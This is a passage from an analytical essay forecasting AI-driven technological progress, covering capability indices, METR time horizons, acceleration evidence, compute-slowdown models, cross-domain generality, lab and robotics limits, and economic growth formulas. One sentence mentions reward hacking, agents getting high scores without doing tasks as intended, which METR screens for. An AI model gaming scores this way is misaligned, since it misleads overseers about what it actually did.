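Both groups measured some of the same models. The horizons in this table are METR's January 2026 estimates, made before it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The ECI column shows Ho and colleagues' estimates of the models' abilities, converted to the ECI scale using the two anchors above.

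| Model | Ability (Ho and colleagues) | Approximate ECI points | 50% time horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 140 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, ability rose by 66% on the original scale and by 20% on the ECI, while the time horizon grew 61-fold. The first two figures describe the same gain and differ only because the two scales have different zero points. Percentage changes in the ECI, including claims that capability has "doubled", are therefore meaningless. The argument from AI trends to technology multiplies percentages, so a forecaster who uses the ECI has to work out instead how much each additional point advances technology.

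The two scales are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that ability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

Each additional 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year. The same models therefore follow a straight line on a chart of the ECI and an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon in hours.

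Ratios of the ECI's growth rates are easier to justify than ratios of its scores. The ECI can rise by twice as many points a year as before, just as a room can warm twice as fast as it did an hour ago, even though 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Comparing rates this way assumes that a point at the top of the scale is worth as much as one at the bottom. Ho and colleagues' formula makes points equal in one technical sense, since each changes the logarithm of a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same amount, but nothing about science or industry makes that the natural unit.

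The time horizon is measured in time and has a true zero, so it can meaningfully double, but equal multiples need not be equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a much larger one.

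Models crossed most of that flat stretch recently. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore come from the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### Whether progress has sped up

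In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. Before seeing the results, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main criterion. It also checked whether leaving out single observations would change which curve forecast best.

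There was strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. But it also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

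These results are good evidence against a single straight line on the three measures, but much weaker evidence about which faster curve is right, because several did nearly as well. Suppose an index now rises by 16 points a year, up from 8 two years ago. If that was a one-time change and the pace now stays at 16, the index will gain 8 points in the next six months and 80 in five years. If the pace instead keeps rising by 4 points each year, the index will gain 8.5 points in six months and 130 in five years. A half-point difference is easily hidden by the noise in model releases, so a six-month test can't distinguish the two, but a long-range forecast depends on which is right.

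The test also can't show what caused the acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and Epoch AI doesn't try to separate these effects. The three measures that accelerated all draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

On 5 November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

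METR warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Results from the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the rate afterwards, as the blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The finding is the best available on the most recent year, but it rests on one company's data and largely on METR's judgement of that data.

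### From twelve hours to a month

METR estimates from its current set of tasks that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The first figure also uses older estimates for models from before 2023. The task set affects the rate too. METR's previous set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* uses one work-month (167 hours) as a milestone and compares it to a new hire's first project. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would take 3.8 doublings, or about 11, 16 or 24 months depending on the doubling time. The next table also includes calculations from both ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

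| True horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 15 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| 12 hours | 11 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The starting point matters at least as much as the growth rate. The earliest date is June 2026 and the latest is late 2028, and even that range assumes one of the three rates continues unchanged.

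The choice of period also implies an assumption about what caused the growth. The 89-day rate comes almost entirely from the years in which developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, which puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the catch-up in reinforcement learning compute is over. The 196-day rate averages over seven years, most of them before reasoning models existed, and would underestimate future growth if the recent speedup is permanent.

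The tasks behind the 12-hour figure can't be used to check the result, because a work-month is about ten times the length at which METR calls its measurements unreliable. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also advises against extending the lines much past that point. Automated AI research might have sped up progress by then, and compute limits might slow it down around 2030.

A different objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does inside the companies that build it, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that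 would take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is far below 12 hours, as Naam says, but it implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's rates. At 80% success, the threshold Naam uses, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth and fits his complaint. Two data points per curve can't support much, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they show how the same agents could appear to improve quickly at one threshold and hardly at all at another.

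### What a compute slowdown would do

All these extrapolations use the calendar as their only input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace it with compute. Their model has three steps:

1. The horizon depends on effective compute. Its growth rate is therefore an elasticity, e, times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
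2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. Companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate as the total.

Together these give

growth of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic. The paper estimates e at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the horizon grows about 3.5-fold a year and doubles every 6.7 months, close to the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. Halving compute's growth rate, so that compute only doubles each year, would lengthen the horizon's doubling time to about 13 months.

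Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Their model then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

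The forecast depends on e staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for that levelling-off makes the delays longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

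The most contestable assumption is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a loop in which AI systems speed up their own progress by doing the research. Including human researchers' contribution made little difference, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But in that version OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster.

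METR's findings at Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with a model in which e and r are constant. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration there, but strict proportionality would require compute growth to have sped up too. The model could fit the findings if experimental compute had grown faster than training compute. In that case, the third step would fail, but the link to compute would still hold.

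Some of the projected delay has also become less likely since 2025. From Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, all three of METR's rates lead to a one-month horizon at 50% reliability by about February 2028, too early for a compute slowdown that starts in 2028 to delay it much. The slowdown is more likely to delay a one-month horizon at 80% reliability. METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, which leaves about seven doublings. They would take until late 2027 at the fastest rate, but until the second half of 2028 or the end of 2029 at the other two, so a compute slowdown would still delay the milestone at those rates.

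## Whether capability grows at one rate across domains

The argument's third premise is that capabilities in different domains rise together. The strong version holds that one number, such as the ECI, describes all of a model's skills, so it can be used to predict how well the model will do at chemistry, law or programming. The weak version requires only that skills grow at similar rates, even if their levels are very different.

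A forecast of general technological progress needs only the weak form, along with an estimate of how far the slower skills lag. Developing a drug or a battery takes calculation, judgement and work with physical materials, and the skill in which AI is weakest can delay the whole project. Suppose AI has a 12-hour horizon in programming and a 7-minute horizon in another necessary skill, and both double every 131 days. The second skill will reach any given horizon about 2.4 years after programming does, so a forecaster can add 2.4 years to the programming dates. But if the second skill doubles only every 262 days, it will reach 12 hours 4.8 years after programming and one work-month 6.2 years after, and the error in a forecast based on programming will keep growing.

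### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers have tested the strong form with a method from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a hidden quantity that accounts for as much of the shared variation in scores as possible.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar factor in language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). It rose with model size, though with diminishing returns, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in test results, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). An analysis of far fewer models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, corresponding roughly to comprehension, language modelling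 and reasoning.

Studies of newer models mostly support a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main sample was 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the largest component accounted for 79% of the total variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use didn't form a separate factor.

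Zhu also tried to predict each of those four scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but that small advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Predictions from the average were still typically off by almost half a standard deviation, which is a lot for anyone who needs to know about one particular skill.

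Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks will therefore correlate strongly if the models span several years, even if the skills tested have little in common. Epoch AI gives this caution about its own analysis, which found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category of benchmarks and 0.68 between categories. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its true size is very uncertain.

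A forecaster has no reason to remove the time trend, since it contains the real progress, but a correlation doesn't measure how fast anything grows. If each new model gains ten points in mathematics and one point in chart reading, the two scores correlate perfectly even though one rises ten times as fast. The general factor is good evidence that models strong in one digital skill tend to be strong in others, but it's almost no evidence for the weak form of the premise.

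Reasoning models may also have weakened the correlation between skills. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the largest component of scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to support a strong conclusion. Three components always account for all the variation among four models, so the largest must account for at least a third even if the skills are unrelated. Zhu's later and much larger sample still has one dominant factor.

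How models depart from the single factor seems to depend partly on their developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step tasks with tools but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models scored higher on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, than their overall ability predicted, while several of Anthropic's Claude models scored lower. They take this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills.

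All these analyses concern work on a computer. Zhu even excluded the leaderboard's only benchmark combining text and images from the main analysis, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Such data can't establish whether a general factor found in them also measures skill at physical tasks, such as using a pipette or a wrench.

### Time horizons outside software

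METR has tested the weak form more directly by estimating time horizons in several domains. It reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Time horizons can differ widely between domains, as an example from Epoch AI shows. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer screen, people complete about 73% of the tasks and take a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%, which suggests a 50% horizon of less than two minutes, compared with more than two hours for GPT-5 on software tasks. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. The OSWorld scores are from an earlier generation of models, so they are a poor guide to current performance, but they do show that the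 time a person needs for a task can be a very bad measure of how hard it is for an AI system.

METR's result supports the weak form for skills that researchers can turn into benchmarks. To measure a horizon, they need self-contained tasks, human completion times and a clear rule for success, and much real work has no such rule. In METR's original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. So even in software, agents are better at passing tests than at producing work that someone would accept.

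Models also score lower on more realistic tasks in biology. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to an earlier benchmark of biology research tasks. Models must give open answers instead of multiple-choice ones, and must find documents or work with files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier benchmark, depending on the model.

These gaps are differences in level, which the weak form allows. They would count against it if they widened over time, but detecting this requires repeated measurements of realistic work, and most of the long-running records cover tidy tasks.

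### Why skills that a computer can check may improve faster

One reason to expect capability to differ across domains in growth rate as well as level is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and some attempts are harder to score than others. Tests can score a program in seconds at almost no cost, and proof-checking software can do the same for a formal proof. A business plan or a new theory needs a human judge, who is slower and may disagree with other judges. Scoring an attempt through a laboratory experiment may take weeks.

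If an automatic check takes ten seconds, one computer can score 8,640 attempts a day. If each check is instead a ten-day experiment, a laboratory would have to run 86,400 experiments at once to match that rate, with staff, materials and space for all of them.

This would explain why Epoch AI found acceleration on measures that draw heavily on mathematics and programming, and why newer models kept scoring above Zhang and colleagues' curve in mathematics.

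Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. A computer can also score the problems in WeirdML V2, but progress there didn't accelerate. The mathematics training that Cheng and colleagues studied carried over to other tasks in only one of their two models. Automatic checking makes fast improvement in a skill possible, but developers still have to train for that skill or find training that carries over to it.

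The range of skills that software can score may also grow. Developers can build simulated workplaces in which software scores the outcome, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design such training environments. A skill that improves slowly today might improve faster once someone finds an easy way to score it, but the score could then rise faster than the skill. METR has to review its test runs for *reward hacking*, in which an agent obtains a high score without doing the task as intended.

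### A trial at the laboratory bench

Biology offers a direct comparison between skill on paper and results in physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given objectives and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

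The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models like the ones they used had outperformed experts on biological benchmarks.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked across four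 of the tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). These results fit a modest benefit better than a large one, but they are also compatible with no benefit.

The results only partly fit the idea that AI could supply the knowledge but not the manual skill. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. These were failures of digital work, and novices may not have known enough to notice them. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn from video than from text.

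All the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of those sequence errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still cites this trial for the effect of AI on novices' laboratory work. The review compares it with a 2026 study of eight sets of purely digital biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast is consistent with a lag in physical work, but accuracy on a digital task and completion of a laboratory procedure are different outcomes, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't measure the lag.

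### Robots and the supply of physical data

Hong and colleagues measured what AI does for people who carry out physical work. Faster growth in the physical economy might also require machines that do the work, and in some settings they already can. In a test for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks that require software skills, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol on a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of fluid between containers, and the robot assembled DNA.

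The model did the programming, but engineers had already built a machine that could move liquid accurately between known positions. Engineers can often rearrange physical work in this way, and where they do, progress in that work may follow progress in software. A robot in a home, on a building site or in an ordinary laboratory has a harder job because it has to recognise unfamiliar objects, judge how firmly to grip them and recover when something slips.

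Developers have far less data for training those skills than they had for language models. People had already written the text for their own purposes, but almost nobody records the forces and joint movements involved in washing a pan. Video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed. Developers therefore have to pay people to operate robots or wear sensors, or let the robots practise.

The language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 70 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Recording 70 million hours of robot data in a year would take 35,000 people, each operating one robot for 2,000 hours. A robot might need many fewer hours, because an hour of camera and sensor readings contains far more raw data than an hour of reading. However, much of the extra data is repetitive, and this rough calculation can't show how many fewer hours would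 be enough.

Hours are also an awkward unit for robot training data, because a robot that has spent a thousand hours in one kitchen may cope worse in a new one than a robot that has spent ten hours in each of a hundred kitchens. Hoffmann's formula for language models uses only the number of parameters and tokens. A useful scaling law for robots would have to relate success in unfamiliar places to the number of places and objects in the training data, as well as to the hours.

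Simulation makes robot practice cheaper and restores automatic checking, because the software can detect whether, for example, a cup reached the shelf. Skills learned in simulation transfer to real robots only to the extent that the simulation models friction, soft materials and contact accurately. Deployed robots could supply more realistic data, and more of it as their number grew, but robots first have to be good enough for someone to deploy them.

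Reliable work also requires much more than a successful demonstration. A robot that performs 500 operations a shift fails five times a shift on average if it succeeds at 99% of them, and about once in 20 shifts if it succeeds at 99.99%. Someone can rerun a failed program, but a dropped flask may ruin a week's work. The DNA assembly in *ABC-Bench* shows that a model could do the task, but one success doesn't show whether a robot would succeed 99% or 99.99% of the time. Forecasts of physical output depend heavily on that difference because it determines how many people have to stand by.

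### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues consider what follows if AI becomes very good at AI research before it becomes good at most other work. They distinguish the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs to raise economic output. Better algorithms increase narrow capability, which helps AI find still better algorithms. Broad capability is not part of this loop, so AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy doesn't.

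How much the economy benefits depends on how strongly broad capability responds to better algorithms:

growth of broad capability = elasticity of broad capability to algorithmic efficiency × growth of algorithmic efficiency

In a hypothetical example, algorithmic efficiency grows by 50% a year and the elasticity of broad capability with respect to it is 0.4, so broad capability grows by 20%. If AI research then raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency to 80% but the elasticity falls to 0.2, broad capability grows by only 16%, so broad progress slows even though algorithmic progress has accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues think the elasticity could fall this way if scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back more practical skills.

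The elasticity of broad capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The *superelasticity* is the percentage change in that elasticity for each 1% rise in efficiency. Algorithmic progress accelerates if the total feedback from algorithmic efficiency to the pace of new improvements has a strength above 1. Broad capability accelerates only if the sum of the feedback strength and the superelasticity also exceeds 1. If the feedback strength is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. Each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would then raise the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about 58% and lower that of broad capability by about 21%.

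Nobody has measured this superelasticity for broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues judge that a similar term for the ECI is close to zero, because the index has risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But the ECI combines scores from benchmarks, which tend to test work that is easy to score, so the relationship could weaken in construction or medicine even if it stays steady for the index.

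Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division into two capabilities is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of what a computer can check, including programming, games and mathematics. They suggest that long-standing mathematical puzzles might be solved and computational chemistry might yield new materials while messier fields moved slowly. They also expect progress within AI research to be uneven, with AI helping more to make models cheaper to run, which is easy to test, than to design new architectures, which is expensive to test.

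A serious objection to treating today's lags as permanent is that narrow gains could also spread to other domains. While trying to raise benchmark scores, an AI system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would help most where data is scarce. If robots needed only a hundredth of the recorded practice, the 35,000 operators in the earlier calculation would fall to 350, and physical skill might for a while improve faster than programming.

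These spillovers depend on AI finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI research agents will make steady gains on benchmarks yet remain less effective at breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments. Such algorithms would also reduce the number of experiments needed, but they wouldn't make cells grow faster. If spillovers were already strong, progress on messy and physical tasks should have sped up along with progress on well-specified ones. METR found that capability at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, but that finding applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether progress on the others has sped up too.

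## How research effort becomes technology

The argument's fourth premise is that capability turns into technology at a stable rate. Even if AI systems could do research, a forecaster would need to know how much new technology each increase in research effort produces. Economists have studied this relationship for human researchers for decades, and forecasts of AI-driven progress mostly use the economists' formula.

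### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual form of the formula in 1995. In the version that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses, it is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- S is research effort.
- A is the level of technology already reached. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.
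- λ is the elasticity of the pace of progress to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, to allow for duplicated work.
- β sets how much harder the next improvement becomes as technology advances.
- α is a constant that makes the units match.

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, because A keeps rising. Steady progress therefore requires research effort to keep growing, and in the long run

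growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year. Suddenly doubling the number of researchers would raise that rate by 68% at first, but growth would fall back to 1.25% as ideas got harder to find. Technology would end up about 24% more advanced than it would have been without the doubling. A lasting increase in technology's growth rate requires research effort to grow faster, which is why forecasters care so much about the growth rate of AI research effort.

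The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They divided the growth rate in various industries, products and firms by the effective number of researchers who produced it, and found that this ratio, research productivity, was falling sharply. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip companies kept the trend smooth by adding researchers. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, reported that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year.

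Other evidence points to the same conclusion. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews further studies of the research needed for technological improvement, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes many more researchers than the first. The objection is fair, and it shows that estimates of how quickly research gets harder depend heavily on the unit of progress. At 6.8% a year, each doubling of chip density takes about 14% more researchers than the one before. For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values imply that each doubling of TFP raises the research effort needed to sustain the same growth about ninefold. These figures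 aren't directly comparable, since a chip with twice the transistors is not worth twice as much. But a forecaster who took the chip figure as typical of all technology would be far too optimistic.

The historical range is also narrow. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020. Their forecast applies the same formula to a ten-million-fold rise in a decade. (Economists and AI forecasters also use the formula for AI research itself, with better algorithms as the technology.)

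### When only part of the work speeds up

The idea production function treats research effort as a single quantity, but a research project combines thinking with things like growing cells, machining parts and waiting for test results. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and becomes k times faster, then

speed-up of the project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how the parts of a task that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole. If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project runs 4.8 times faster. If thinking takes 50% of the time, the same speedup makes the project run about twice as fast. In the 80% case, making thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises the project's speedup only from 4.8 to 5.0, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

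This is a problem for the premise that the conversion rate is stable. In the 80% example, making thinking 1% faster initially makes the project about 0.8% faster. Once thinking is 100 times faster, another 1% increase in its speed makes the project only 0.04% faster. A forecaster who measured the effect early and assumed it stayed constant would overestimate the gain at that point about twentyfold.

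Thinking 100 times faster would produce Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology only if thinking took up about 91% of the original research time. If it took up less, AI would also have to shorten the rest of the work, which it might do, for example, by choosing better experiments. In the project that is 80% thinking, halving the experimental time would raise the speedup from 4.8 to 9.3, whereas even faster thinking alone could not raise it above 5.

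Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single project can finish, but technological progress depends on how many projects succeed each year. A laboratory that can't shorten a five-year study might run ten at once and report ten times as many results after five years. Amodei argues that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. But ten studies need more equipment, materials and space than one, and AI can't supply those through reasoning alone.

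### How far thinking can replace other inputs

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can use more thinking to make up for a shortage of something else. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a fixed amount of another. If σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much there is of everything else.

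Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls tasks of the second kind weak links. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near that much more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones accepts that AI could speed up economic growth, but expects large gains only after machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

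Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model weak links with a formula that can be written as

output = (sum over tasks of share × quantity^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Each quantity here is relative to its starting level, and each share is the task's part of total cost at the start. Suppose that machines provide unlimited amounts of some tasks, which make up a share s of costs, while the quantities of the others stay fixed. If σ is below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

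(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports two of Jones's illustrations. In the first, software is about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would not raise output much. The formula gives a gain of 2% if σ is 0.5. In the second, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, but the result depends heavily on σ.

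The next table shows this, along with the same calculation for research. It uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that cognitive work makes up 70% of research inputs and their λ of 0.75, and it holds laboratories and equipment fixed.

| σ | Output when half of all inputs become unlimited | Initial pace of research when thinking becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times as high | 1.25 times as fast |
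| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 37 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Research could become ten times as fast with the same laboratories only if σ were above about 0.72. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 between tasks and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. Both figures describe the production of goods and services in general, and substitution may be easier or harder in research.

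Substitution also becomes easier over time, because people find new ways to hand a task to a machine. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past productivity growth to such automation. They calculate that if no tasks had been automated after 1950, total factor productivity growth in American private businesses up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. However, they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

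Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have across American business. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than workers, as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the equations give infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

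Both versions take their rate of improvement from the history of earlier machines, not from the growth of AI capability. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions and have changed as the paper was revised. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, March 2026) quoted an earlier draft in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. By July, the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

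Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models growth if no weak links remain. He assumes that AI systems can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that compute keeps growing. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on, including scientific work, and the growth rate of compute then determines the rate of technological progress. With the values of λ and β above, doubling research compute every year would raise the level of technology by about 24% a year.

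Scaling would predict technology most directly in this case, although the relevant growth is in the compute available for running AI, not for training it. Restrepo finds fast but not runaway growth. That result depends partly on treating compute growth as given, so that better technology cannot make compute grow faster.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

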